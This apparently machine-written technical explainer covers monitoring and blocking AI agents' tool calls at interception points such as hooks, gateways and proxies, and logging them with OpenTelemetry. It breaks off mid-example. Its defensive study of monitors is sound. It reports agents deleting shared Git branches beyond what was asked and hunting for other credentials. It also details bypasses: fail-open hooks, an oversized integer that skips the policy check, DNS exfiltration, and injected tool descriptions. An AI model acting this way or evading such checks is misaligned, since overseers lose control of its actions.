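# Monitoring AI agents' prompts and tool calls at the API boundary, and intervening when they misbehave

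## How an agent acts through API calls

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly gets its next action from a language model and carries it out. The model only produces text, so to change anything in the world the agent needs tools, such as a shell that runs commands on a computer, a database connection or a web service that sends email. It reaches both the model and the tools through application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats in which one program sends requests to another.

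The API boundary consists of two interfaces, one for messages to the model and one for requests to tools. Software at this boundary can record and evaluate what passes through and, in some positions, block it before it has any effect. The software doesn't need access to the model's internals, which most companies that run agents don't have.

### One turn of the loop

An agent starts by putting the user's request into a prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives in one request: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, and the record of earlier steps and their results. What follows is a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays out roughly like this:

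1. The agent program sends the model the prompt, with a list of available tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model returns a response containing one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments.
3. The agent program reads the name and the arguments, runs the tool and collects the output, which is the tool result.
4. The agent program sends a new prompt, made of the old one plus the model's response and the tool result, and the loop returns to step 2.

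The loop ends when the model returns a response for a reason other than to use a tool, most often because it has a final answer. Anthropic says the model "never runs anything on its own."

The gap between steps 2 and 3 matters most for a monitor, because the tool call has arrived but has not yet run. At that point the call is just data in the agent program's memory, and ordinary code can inspect it and decline to run it. Some tools don't leave this gap. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the agent program sees them. A check inside the agent program can log such a call but can't block it.

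Prompts grow with every pass because each one includes the earlier steps. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request. A "turn" there means everything between a user's message and the agent's answer, so it may include many passes through the loop. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of prompts, tool calls and tool results.

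### What a tool call contains

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work within a code project. Programmers who use Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, keep some branches on their own machines and others in a remote repository shared by the team. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

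In the format of Anthropic's API, a call like that would look roughly as follows (the branch names here are invented):

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "bash",
  "input": {
    "command": "git push origin --delete old-login old-search"
  }
}
```

The `type` field marks this part of the response as a tool call rather than text for the user. The agent program later uses the unique `id` to match the result to the call. The `name` field identifies the tool, here a shell, and `input` holds the arguments in the format the tool's definition requires. The command tells Git to delete two branches from `origin`, the usual name for the shared repository.

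A monitor that reads only the tool's name can determine almost nothing about the call, because agents also use the same shell to list files and run tests. The dangerous command is in one string inside `input`. The call also doesn't show whether the user wanted the branches deleted, so the monitor has to check the user's messages in the prompt.

Once the command has run, the agent program sends back a tool result. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the result's `tool_use_id` field repeats the label of the call, `content` carries the output, and an optional `is_error` flag marks a failure. If a monitor blocks the delete, it can return the reason as the tool result, and the model can then propose something else.

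Agents use many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a program offering tools answers a `tools/list` message with their names, descriptions and argument formats. When the program receives a `tools/call` message with a tool's name and arguments, it runs that tool.

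An agent's tools affect how hard it is to monitor. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains that he returned to MCP that year partly because he finds its tools easier to audit and control than a shell with internet access. A call to a tool named `delete_remote_branch` with a single argument is easier to interpret than a shell command, which can do almost anything.

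### Four causes, one kind of evidence

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and any of them could have produced the branch deletion.

The agent may have been overeager, meaning that it took a step that served the user's task but went beyond what the user authorised. If so, it had the facts right, including that the branches were shared, and deleted them anyway because the user had asked for a tidy repository. Anthropic finds this behaviour tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to detect. Another agent in the log hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, which looks like reasonable problem-solving, but the agent may not have been authorised to use them.

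An agent may also have misjudged how far the damage would reach. It can mistake a shared branch for its own, or a shared resource for one used only for testing.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. This is possible because tool results are added to the next prompt, so the model receives that text in the same stream as the user's request. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. One piece of feedback contains a planted instruction, and the model returns a database call that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. In the branch case, a comment in a project file could contain such an instruction.

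Finally, the agent may pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. When Anthropic described its four causes, it had not seen this one in practice, though it evaluates each model for it before release. Similarly, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' trajectories over five months, and no real conversation set off the highest alert level, which is reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. Because a monitor can only flag behaviour it recognises, the lack of highest-level alerts is better evidence against clumsy scheming than against well-hidden scheming.

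Whatever the cause, the branches vanish only if a delete command runs, and the agent can start that command only through a tool call. The JSON would look the same in all four cases. A monitor can therefore prevent the deletion without working out the motive, and Anthropic draws exactly this conclusion: block the action, whichever threat produced it. (The argument covers only what the agent declares in a call, and a program that one permitted call has started can go on to do things that never appear as calls.)

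Recognising the dangerous call is harder than blocking it, because the same command is harmless if the user typed "delete old-login and old-search from the remote". The monitor therefore has to compare the action with what the user authorised.

### Recording a call and holding it

A monitor can log the delete command, or it can block the command until a check passes. People often call both "monitoring", but they give very different protection. Yuan and colleagues point out that observability platforms, which developers use to trace what their agents do, record a tool call only after the agent has attempted it. The team could use a log to find out which branches were deleted and when, which would help them restore the branches if a colleague still had a copy, but the log wouldn't prevent the deletion.

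Some effects of an agent's actions can't be undone. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that holds agents' actions at the edge of the machine they run on. The system can stage a change to stored data and commit it later, but according to the paper, an effect on an outside party, such as a message, is irreversible once sent. In long runs, early errors also compound over later steps, and a log read afterwards can't correct the run, as Cruz (2026) stresses in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*.

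Holding a call means interrupting the loop between steps 2 and 3. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives a formal version. Let *s* be the state of the environment before the call, *t* the proposed call, and Δ a function that predicts the state the call would lead to. The procedure is then:

- The monitor suspends the call and computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*).
- It applies the policy Π, the written rules for what to allow, to the predicted state.
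- If Π(*s′*) = Block, the tool doesn't run, the state remains *s*, and the agent receives feedback. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state.

In the branch example, *s* could contain the list of remote branches and the names of any the user has asked to delete. The policy would block every *s′* that is missing a branch the user did not name. This rule would block the agent's attempt but allow a deletion the user explicitly requested.

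Yuan and colleagues add a third outcome, "pending", in which the agent waits for a person to decide. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call.

Holding a call while it is checked delays the agent, and the length of the delay depends on the check. The AEGIS system, which matches the text of each call against fixed patterns and rules, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model's response commonly takes between one and thirty seconds. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents is slower and reads conversations after the fact. Lower latency could eventually allow it to check actions before they happen, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Where a check is too slow to run before each call, recording the calls can still be worthwhile, as long as people understand that recording doesn't block them.

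### The reference monitor

Computer security has an old standard for checks of this sort, the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run any program.

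Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, it must run every time, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. NIST, the US standards agency, includes the same three requirements in its current catalogue of security controls, in an entry that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

The study also showed how one Honeywell computer fell short. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system was working on the program's behalf. The operating system would therefore have had to count as part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large for anyone to verify.

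The agent takes the place of the untrusted user. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent policies, lets the agent propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals. It is easy to break this by accident. If the rule against deleting remote branches sits in a settings file that the agent's own shell can edit, the monitor is not tamper-proof. If the rule covers a dedicated Git tool but the agent can run the same command in `bash`, the monitor doesn't always run. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that the place of the check determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

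Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely causes the most trouble. By default, Agenra runs its checks in a compact core whose functions have mathematical proofs. A second language model used to check calls can take into account what "clean up" probably meant, which a fixed rule can't, but nobody can test such a model completely, so it doesn't meet the standard. A monitor that does meet the standard can still enforce a bad policy. If no rule covers deleting remote branches, the monitor will allow the deletion.

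### Two ways to be wrong

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

Suppose an agent makes 1,010 calls in a week, of which 1,000 are harmless and 10 are dangerous. The monitor blocks 4 of the harmless calls and 8 of the dangerous ones. Its false positive rate is 4 out of 1,000, or 0.4%, and its false negative rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. It judged 99.4% of all calls correctly, even though it let a fifth of the dangerous ones through.

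Lowering a monitor's false negative rate tends to raise its false positive rate. A monitor could eliminate false negatives by blocking every call, but it would be useless, and it could eliminate false positives by allowing every call. Anthropic reports both rates for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that has a model approve or block calls in the user's place. The false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, and the false negative rate was 17% on 52 real overeager actions. Because there were only 52 overeager actions, a different result on one of them would change the false negative rate by about two percentage points.

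At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 300 harmless calls will have 1.2 of them wrongly blocked on average. If the errors were independent and each one ended the run, only about 30% of such runs would finish. Anthropic's system instead returns the refusal to the agent as a tool result, so after a false positive the agent usually has to retry only once.

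## Choosing where to intercept

An interception point is a place in the software where a monitor can read a call and hold it before it takes effect. A call usually passes through several, and each exposes different parts of it. The command that deleted the remote branches arrived in a response from the model provider, which a proxy between the agent and the provider could have read. After the agent program unpacked the command, a wrapper around the shell tool could have refused it. So could a hook, which is a function the agent program runs before or after each tool call. The shell then started Git, which connected to the server holding the repository. A web proxy could have cut that connection if Git was using HTTPS. A gateway in front of the MCP tool servers would not have received the command, because the agent used its shell instead of an MCP tool.

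*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes what the first four places in this table can pass to a policy. The fifth is the proxy in front of the model.

| Place | What it can read | What it can stop | Cost to install | What goes round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's process | Every argument and the tool's definition, but no network destination | Any tool the developer has wrapped | A code change in each agent | Built-in and unwrapped tools |
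| Hook in a coding agent | Tool name and input; a path or web address for the agent's own file and fetch tools | Any call for which the agent runs the hook | A script and a settings file on each machine | Whatever a permitted command does later |
| Gateway for MCP servers | Tool name and arguments; the caller's identity comes from the gateway's settings | MCP calls sent through it | A service to run, and new addresses in each agent | Shell commands, local tool servers, direct connections |
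| Outgoing web proxy | The destination; fields of a JSON body if the body is readable | Web connections and requests | Network rules, plus certificates for decryption | Local actions and other protocols |
| Proxy to the model provider | The whole prompt and the model's response | A prompt, or a tool call if the proxy holds the response | A new model address and new keys | Anything a running program does without asking the model |

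Only the last of these receives the user's request by default. The others receive the command to delete two branches, but not the request to "clean up old branches", unless someone passes it along.

Many actions escape checks at all five placements. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, and works out which of them each placement would check. A gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP checks one path for certain, and the agent program's own permission check covers five. Another five escape every check outside the operating system's kernel, including jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler and processes that keep running after the call that started them has returned. Toyoda and colleagues ran only four of the 15 paths and assessed the rest by reading designs. The paper also seems to understate what hooks cover, since it gives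 Claude Code's file-writing tools as an example of a path that agent-side checks miss, but Claude Code does run hooks before those tools.

Combining two of these interception points adds less coverage than one might hope. When Toyoda and colleagues combined the agent's own check with a gateway, the two checked all seven tool calls in the test, but the other eight actions (direct connections, new processes, file writes and credential reads) took effect without any policy check.

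### Wrappers and hooks

To add a wrapper, a developer replaces each tool function with one that checks each call against the policy first. This takes a few lines per tool, but it guards only the tools the developer has wrapped. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its kit for building agents, describes checks of this sort. A tool guardrail can allow a call, skip it and return a message, or end the run with an error. It covers functions that the developer has defined as tools, but not tools that OpenAI hosts or the kit's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and applying patches. If a developer wrote a guardrail against deleting branches and then gave the agent the built-in shell, the guardrail wouldn't stop the agent from deleting branches through the shell. For shell commands, OpenAI recommends pausing for human approval instead.

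The kit also runs its checks on user input alongside the model by default to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool when a check fails. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the model wait for the checks to finish.

Hooks suit agents that people install rather than write. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, connected one policy service to five frameworks, through these blocking hooks:

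- `PreToolUse` in Claude Code
- `beforeShellExecution` in Cursor
- `before_tool_call` in OpenClaw
- `on_tool_start` in LangChain
- `@before_tool_call` in CrewAI

In each of them, the tool doesn't run until the policy check returns a decision, which took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 decisions. This works only if the framework calls the hook, as Uchibeke acknowledges. Some frameworks also supply the check themselves. LangChain offers a component that compares each tool call with a policy and saves the run's state while a person decides, and Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a similar one.

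By default, a monitor that runs as a Claude Code hook doesn't block a tool call when the hook fails. Claude Code passes the tool's name and input to a script, which can block the call by printing a "deny" decision or exiting with code 2. According to Anthropic, exit code 1 normally doesn't block the call, although it is the usual sign of an error on Unix systems. A script that times out or doesn't exist doesn't block it either. The call goes on to Claude Code's ordinary permission check, so one mistyped path in a settings file can switch a monitor off, with only an error notice in the transcript. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `"block"`, which makes a broken hook stop the call.

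Rules written for existing tools can also miss actions taken through new ones. Hooks for the `Bash` tool have run for shell commands that the agent starts through the `Monitor` tool only since version 2.1.314. Anthropic describes the filter that picks out particular shell commands as best-effort, and advises people to put hard prohibitions in the permission system. However, hooks from settings files also run inside subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts. User and project settings can't disable hooks that an administrator defines in managed settings, which partly meets Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

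### The agent gateway

A gateway is a separate service through which calls must pass, so one team can run it for many agents. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, designs a system around one for agents that manage Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. The gateway sits between the agents and all their MCP tool servers. It authenticates the agent and the user behind it. For each call, it then sends a policy engine the identities of the agent and user, the tool, the arguments and facts about the session.

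The arguments matter even for tools much narrower than a shell. A tool called `k8s_scale` sets how many copies of a service run. Three copies may be fine, while zero takes the service offline. Podala Narasimha's example policy refuses zero everywhere. It allows reading within the parts of the cluster assigned to the agent, allows proposed code changes to approved repositories, and holds disruptive changes to production until a person approves them. In the same policy language, Rego, a rule for the branch deletion might look like this (the tool and field names are invented):

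```rego
deny contains "the user did not name this branch" if {
  input.tool == "delete_remote_branch"
  not input.args.branch in input.session.named_branches
}
```

The rule needs a value for `named_branches`, which the gateway can't fill in itself because it doesn't receive the user's messages. The list should come from the program that took the user's request, because an agent under an attacker's control could supply a false one.

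Podala Narasimha's published policy also contains a mistake. It covers restarts in production, but no rule matches a restart in a development area, so the policy denies it by default. The paper's table of permissions makes such changes automatic there. The policy is therefore stricter than intended, which is the safer kind of mistake, and a few test cases would have caught it.

Tool descriptions also need checking, because the model reads them to decide which tool to use. Whoever runs a tool server can plant instructions in a description, possibly months after a company approved the server. In this design, the gateway stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description and argument format at approval. If the hash later changes, the gateway quarantines the server until someone has reviewed it. This check, known as pinning, doesn't catch a description that was malicious from the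 start, or a server that behaves differently while its description stays the same.

A gateway can also hide tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tests an MCP proxy that removes tools the agent isn't allowed to use from its tool list, then checks permission again on each call. Three models still called forbidden tools when given explicit lists of permitted ones. With the proxy, the rate of such calls fell to zero by design, since the proxy refuses them whichever model makes them. The proxy doesn't help if an attacker has tampered with the tool registry, or if the agent delegates to another agent with wider permissions.

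With a gateway, the company has to run another service and get every agent to use it. Many MCP servers run as child processes of the agent on the same machine and exchange messages with it through pipes. Calls to these servers never cross the network, so they bypass the gateway unless the company moves the servers behind it.

### Encryption and the single route

A web proxy between the agent and the internet requires no change to the agent's code, but encryption limits what it can read. To open an HTTPS connection through the proxy, a program sends it an unencrypted request to connect to a named host. Once the proxy has connected them, the program and the host agree on encryption keys that the proxy doesn't have, so it relays data it can't decrypt. It can still record the host's name, the time and the amount of data, but a request to list Git branches and a request to delete them both appear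 as traffic to the same server.

To read more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. The company installs its own certificate authority on the agent's machine, so that programs there accept certificates the proxy issues in the name of other websites. The agent then sets up encryption with the proxy, which reads the request, applies the policy and re-encrypts the request for the real host. The proxy therefore handles every password and access token in that traffic, and programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working unless the company exempts them. Even after decrypting a request, the proxy may not be able to parse it. For example, the proxy that Shaw tested reads the top-level fields of a JSON body, but Git doesn't send deletions as JSON.

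The network is most useful for closing other routes. Podala Narasimha's design blocks the agent from reaching anything except the service that looks up host names, the gateway, and the model provider's address. The network rules name hosts rather than numeric addresses, because numeric addresses change. The agent has no route to the Kubernetes control interface and no credentials for it, since the tool servers hold those. If an agent obtained a credential and reached that interface anyway, the interface would apply some of the same rules again, including the ban on scaling to zero.

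When Toyoda and colleagues tested a forced route by forbidding direct connections, both attempts to connect directly failed, according to the kernel's records. Podala Narasimha's version still leaves two narrow ways out. The published rules let the agent look up any host name, and an attacker can encode data in such lookups. The model provider must also stay reachable, so data can leave in a prompt. The paper contains no measurements of how the whole design performs against attacks.

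### A proxy in front of the model

A proxy between the agent and the model provider doesn't need to fake the provider's certificate, because the agent connects to the proxy's own address instead of the provider's. The encrypted connection ends at the proxy, so the proxy can read everything the agent sends and receives through it.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that PayPal runs for more than 12,000 developers. Developers and applications authenticate with an internal credential, and the gateway adds the provider's key, so a program that tried to call the provider directly would have no key. The gateway holds each request until the policy service approves it, and rejects requests if that service is down. In a benchmark at about 2,260 requests per second, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, not counting any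 work on the response.

By default, though, responses stream back without waiting for the policy service. This keeps the agent fast, but the gateway doesn't hold tool calls. A monitor that checks only requests would first detect the branch deletion in the next prompt, along with the result of running it. To block the call here, the proxy would have to hold back that part of the response until the complete command arrived, because it can't judge half a shell command. PayPal governs tools through a separate MCP hub and is working on bringing tool calls into the same entry point.

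A proxy that can read and hold a response can also alter it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers, which are services that forward requests to model providers. The researchers found some routers inserting malicious code into the tool calls they returned, and one transfer of money out of a wallet that the researchers controlled. Sasidharan and colleagues note that their gateway is a high-value target because it handles credentials for every provider. A company that routes its agents through somebody else's proxy trusts the operator with the agents' actions as well as their prompts.

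### One policy at four points

Companies often enforce one policy at several interception points and expect the same decision at each. Shaw tested this expectation on their own system, Oathpost, where a wrapper, an MCP gateway, a web proxy and a coding-agent hook each translate calls into requests to a single decision service. The service evaluates the policy with two separately written engines and gives no decision if their results differ.

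Shaw used differential testing, which feeds the same input to systems that should behave alike and compares their outputs. Most of the 1,540 test cases were generated to contain awkward values, such as very large integers, unusual spellings of network addresses and look-alike characters. The wrapper's result was the baseline. A recorder on the connection to the decision service captured each request and response, and a dummy tool behind the interception point recorded whether the call got through.

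Not every point could carry every case, and the gaps depended heavily on what the rule was about:

| Subject of the rule | Wrapper | MCP gateway | Web proxy | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument values | 266 | 266 | 266 | 261 |
| Destination of the call | 859 | 3 | 831 | 3 |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | 336 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Identity, permitted tools and call limits | 79 | 68 | 68 | 69 |
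| All cases | 1,540 | 345 | 1,173 | 347 |

When the gateway, the proxy or the hook could carry a case and reached a decision, its result matched the wrapper's. All 1,865 comparisons matched in each of three runs, including the verdict on every rule and the entry in the audit log.

The exceptions were five cases in which the hook never queried the decision service. Each contained an integer with a magnitude of at least 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). Before forwarding a call, the hook measured the size of its input by writing it out with a JSON library. The library accepts only integers in the range that a standard floating-point number can represent exactly, which ends just below 2⁵³. The hook interpreted the library's error to mean that the input was too large and stopped without forwarding the call. At the other three points, the decision service received the same number and denied the call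 because the policy capped that argument at 100.

If the session was set to refuse calls whenever no decision was available, the hook refused the call, with the wrong reason and no decision record. Otherwise it returned no verdict and added one to a counter of missing evidence. The call then passed to the coding agent's own permission check, which might let it run. Oathpost uses the permissive setting by default, even for roles whose policy it is supposed to enforce. An agent could therefore bypass the policy on any call by adding one huge number to its arguments. Shaw demonstrated this on the hook with a stand-in for the decision service and no real coding agent.

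The low numbers for destinations need careful interpretation, since most of the cases that the gateway and the hook couldn't carry (878 of 1,195 and 857 of 1,188, respectively) resulted from how Shaw configured the tests. Other settings might carry them. The remaining cases reflect real limits. For example, none of the three can pass on when a credential expires. The practical danger is that a rule doesn't fail when the facts it needs are missing. If a call arrives with no destination, Oathpost marks the list of permitted destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call. A company could write such a list and still have no control over destinations if it deployed only an MCP gateway with no destination settings.

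Shaw also introduced faults into the interception points to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected the fault in all 2,660 combinations of fault and case where it could make a difference. But when the fault dropped a call's arguments before they reached the decision service, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only comparing the recorded request to the service with the original call revealed the loss. A team that compares only decisions would miss such a fault until a new rule depended on the missing argument.

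Those faults came from the test suite's own catalogue. Small random changes to the source code were harder to catch. Of 149 changes to the interception points, 73 went unnoticed, though some of these made no difference to behaviour. Comparing the two policy engines can't expose an error in code they share. Among 343 usable changes to the engines and their shared code, the engines disagreed on at least one case for 66%, and 25% went unnoticed.

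The median decision time was 39.5 milliseconds through the wrapper, 43.9 through the hook, 54.7 through the web proxy and 91.8 through the MCP gateway. These measurements come from one laptop and one system, which its own author tested with synthetic cases, so the order of the delays is probably more informative than their size.

### Choosing for three kinds of agent

The same four steps work for any agent:

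1. List every way the agent can act: shell, files, MCP tools, direct connections, and tools that run on the provider's servers.
2. For each rule in the policy, find an interception point that receives the facts the rule needs.
3. Close the routes that avoid that point, or record that they remain open.
4. Make the point refuse calls when its check fails. Then send a call that it must refuse, and confirm both the refusal and the log entry. Toyoda and colleagues begin every test run this way, because a control that has started isn't necessarily working.

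A hook is the right choice for one developer's coding agent, because the agent mostly runs shell commands and edits files on the developer's own machine, where a gateway wouldn't receive them. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes Prempti, an experimental tool that works through Claude Code's hooks and needs no administrator rights. It can allow a call, deny it or ask the developer. The advice is to only log what the agent touches for a few sessions, adjust the rules, and then turn on blocking. The developer should check that a crash or a missing file blocks the call, and should keep the rules where the agent's shell can't edit them. Claude Code also runs a hook when the user submits a prompt, so a monitor can save the request to clean up old branches and compare the later command with it.

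The builders of a company's own service agent, such as one that handles refunds, control both the code and the network. They should replace the shell with narrow tools, put those tools behind a gateway that checks arguments, keep the credentials on the tool servers, and block all other outbound connections. A wrapper is then useful for functions that run inside the agent's process and for passing on what the customer asked. It shouldn't be the only check if the agent runs code it has written, because that code may be able to bypass the wrapper and reach the tools.

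A company whose agents come from several vendors can't add wrappers, and the hooks will differ between products or be missing. It should start with the tools, credentials and network it controls. An MCP gateway in front of the company's own systems works for every vendor's agent, including agents that run on the vendor's servers and whose other traffic never crosses the company's network. For agents on its own machines, the company can add a model proxy and a forced route for outbound traffic, and decrypt web traffic only where a rule depends on the content of a request. Where a vendor offers hooks, they can call the same decision service as the gateway. The company should then run a test like Shaw's on its own set-up, sending identical calls through every interception point and comparing both the requests that reach the decision service and the decisions it returns.

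## Logging prompts and tool calls

Suppose the branch deletion got past every check, and a colleague later notices that two branches are missing. The team needs to know who asked for the clean-up, what commands the agent ran, what the model had read before running them, and why the monitor allowed the deletion. Most of this information is available only during the run, so the team has to set up logging beforehand.

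### A record of the branch deletion

The record below, with invented values, would contain the answers to those questions. Fields that begin with `gen_ai` follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. Fields that begin with `log` are invented for this example because OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list has no name for the user's identity or a policy decision.

```json
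{
  "time": "2026-11-30T09:14:07.212Z",
  "log.user": "maria@example.com",
  "gen_ai.agent.id": "repo-helper",
  "gen_ai.agent.version": "3.2.0",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "conv_81c4",
  "trace_id": "4c1f0e9b7a2d4e6f8190a3b5c7d9e0f2",
  "span_id": "9d3e5a7c1b2f4e60",
  "parent_span_id": "a1b2c3d4e5f60718",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.request.model": "example-model",
  "gen_ai.response.model": "example-model-2026-10-01",
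  "log.prompt_ref": "prompts/conv_81c4/request-2",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "bash",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "toolu_01",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
    "command": "git push origin --delete old-login old-search"
  },
  "gen_ai.tool.call.result": "- [deleted] old-login\n- [deleted] old-search",
  "log.policy_decision": "allow",
  "log.policy_rule": "shell-default",
  "log.policy_version": "2026-11-12"
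}
```

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| `time` | When did the monitor decide, and what had already happened? |
| `log.user` | Who asked for the work? |
| Agent `id` and `version` | Which agent acted, and which release of it? |
| `conversation.id` | Which other messages in the session might have authorised the deletion? |
| `trace_id`, `span_id`, `parent_span_id` | Which run did the call belong to, and which step started it? |
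| `request.model`, `response.model` | Which model did the agent ask for, and which one answered? |
| `log.prompt_ref` | What had the user asked for, and what else had the model read? |
| `operation.name`, `tool.name`, `arguments` | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| `tool.call.id` | Which call in the model's response does this record describe? |
| `result` | What did the tool report back? |
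| Policy fields | Which rule allowed the call, and in which version of the policy? |

The prompt is the most useful part of the log for finding the cause. If the agent had read a planted instruction, for example, the prompt would contain it. The log should include the exact prompt for that request, because an agent may not send the model everything that came before. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Agent System Operations*, that many agent frameworks keep only a sliding window of recent messages and may discard early but important instructions. If Maria had begun the session with "only touch my local branches" and the program had since dropped that message, the model would not have received the restriction when it proposed the deletion, but a transcript of the whole session would suggest that it had.

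The two model fields can differ because providers often let customers request a model by a general name and then serve a particular version of it. OpenTelemetry warns that `gen_ai.provider.name` may not match the real provider, since many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

OpenTelemetry reserves the result field for calls that succeeded. A failed call needs an `error.type`, and a blocked call has a policy decision but no tool output. Even a successful result may lack information the team needs. For example, to restore a deleted branch, the team needs to know its last commit (the latest saved version of the code on it), which Git doesn't print when it deletes a branch from a remote repository. The earlier command that listed the branches may have printed it, so the results of harmless calls are worth keeping too.

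### Traces and spans

No single interception point receives everything in the record. Each writes its own entry, and shared identifiers join the entries together afterwards.

OpenTelemetry calls the entry for one operation a span. A span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the operation that started it. A trace is the set of spans that share a trace identifier, and the parent links arrange them into a tree:

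```
invoke_agent repo-helper
├── chat example-model     model proposes listing the branches
├── execute_tool bash      git branch -r -v
├── chat example-model     model proposes the deletion
└── execute_tool bash      git push origin --delete old-login old-search
```

The record above combines information that this tree stores across several spans. The user's messages belong on the `chat` spans as `gen_ai.input.messages`, the model's responses as `gen_ai.output.messages`, and the developer's standing instructions as `gen_ai.system_instructions`. The agent's name, its version and the conversation identifier go on the `invoke_agent` span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specify that the recording software should fill in the conversation identifier only when it is readily available, so developers who manage the conversation history themselves may have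 to add it.

A team that turns on OpenTelemetry with its default settings would not find the deletion in its log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make the operation's name required and the tool's name recommended, but the arguments and the result are opt-in. The span for the deletion would be called `execute_tool bash`, the same name as the span for the harmless listing before it. Prompts and responses are also off by default. These defaults suit engineers who measure speed and errors and don't want customers' data in their charts. A team that wants a security log has to turn on content recording and confirm with a test call that the full command arrives.

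The names themselves are still changing. As Wang explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved its definitions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, where they are still marked as in development and had no official release by 21 August. Several older names are obsolete:

- `gen_ai.system` is now `gen_ai.provider.name`.
- `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` are now `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`.
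- `gen_ai.prompt` and `gen_ai.completion` have no direct replacement.

Existing recording software is supposed to keep using its old names until the user opts in to the new ones, so two agents in one company can easily record the same fact under different names. An alert that searches for only one name will miss the other agent's records without raising an error. It is safer to convert all records to one set of names on arrival and to store the version of the conventions with each record.

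### Following work through subagents

Suppose the main agent hands the clean-up to a subagent called `branch-cleaner`. If the subagent starts a new trace, its deletion will look like a separate run that nobody asked for. To prevent this, the main agent has to pass the subagent the trace identifier and the identifier of its own current span, which the subagent records as its parent. The subagent does the same for anything it starts.

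The usual carrier is a short string called `traceparent`, defined by the World Wide Web Consortium. For a call to an MCP tool, a finalised proposal in the Model Context Protocol puts the string in a field called `_meta`, next to the arguments:

```json
"params": {
  "name": "delete_remote_branch",
  "arguments": { "branch": "old-login" },
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-4c1f0e9b7a2d4e6f8190a3b5c7d9e0f2-9d3e5a7c1b2f4e60-01"
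  }
}
```

The four parts of `traceparent` are the format's version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag for whether the caller is recording the trace. The tool server copies the trace identifier into its own spans, so its work appears under the agent's call. The proposal fixes the exact spelling of the key because a server that looked for `traceparent` under another name would break the trace.

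A trace identifier only groups records. Any program can write any value into `traceparent`, so it doesn't prove who asked for the work. For that, Podala Narasimha proposes that the gateway exchange the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user, in a field called `sub`, and the agent, in a field called `act`. The tool server then permits only what both of them may do. The underlying standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, also allows one `act` inside another, which gives a readable chain of delegation:

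```json
{
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "branch-cleaner",
    "act": { "sub": "repo-helper" }
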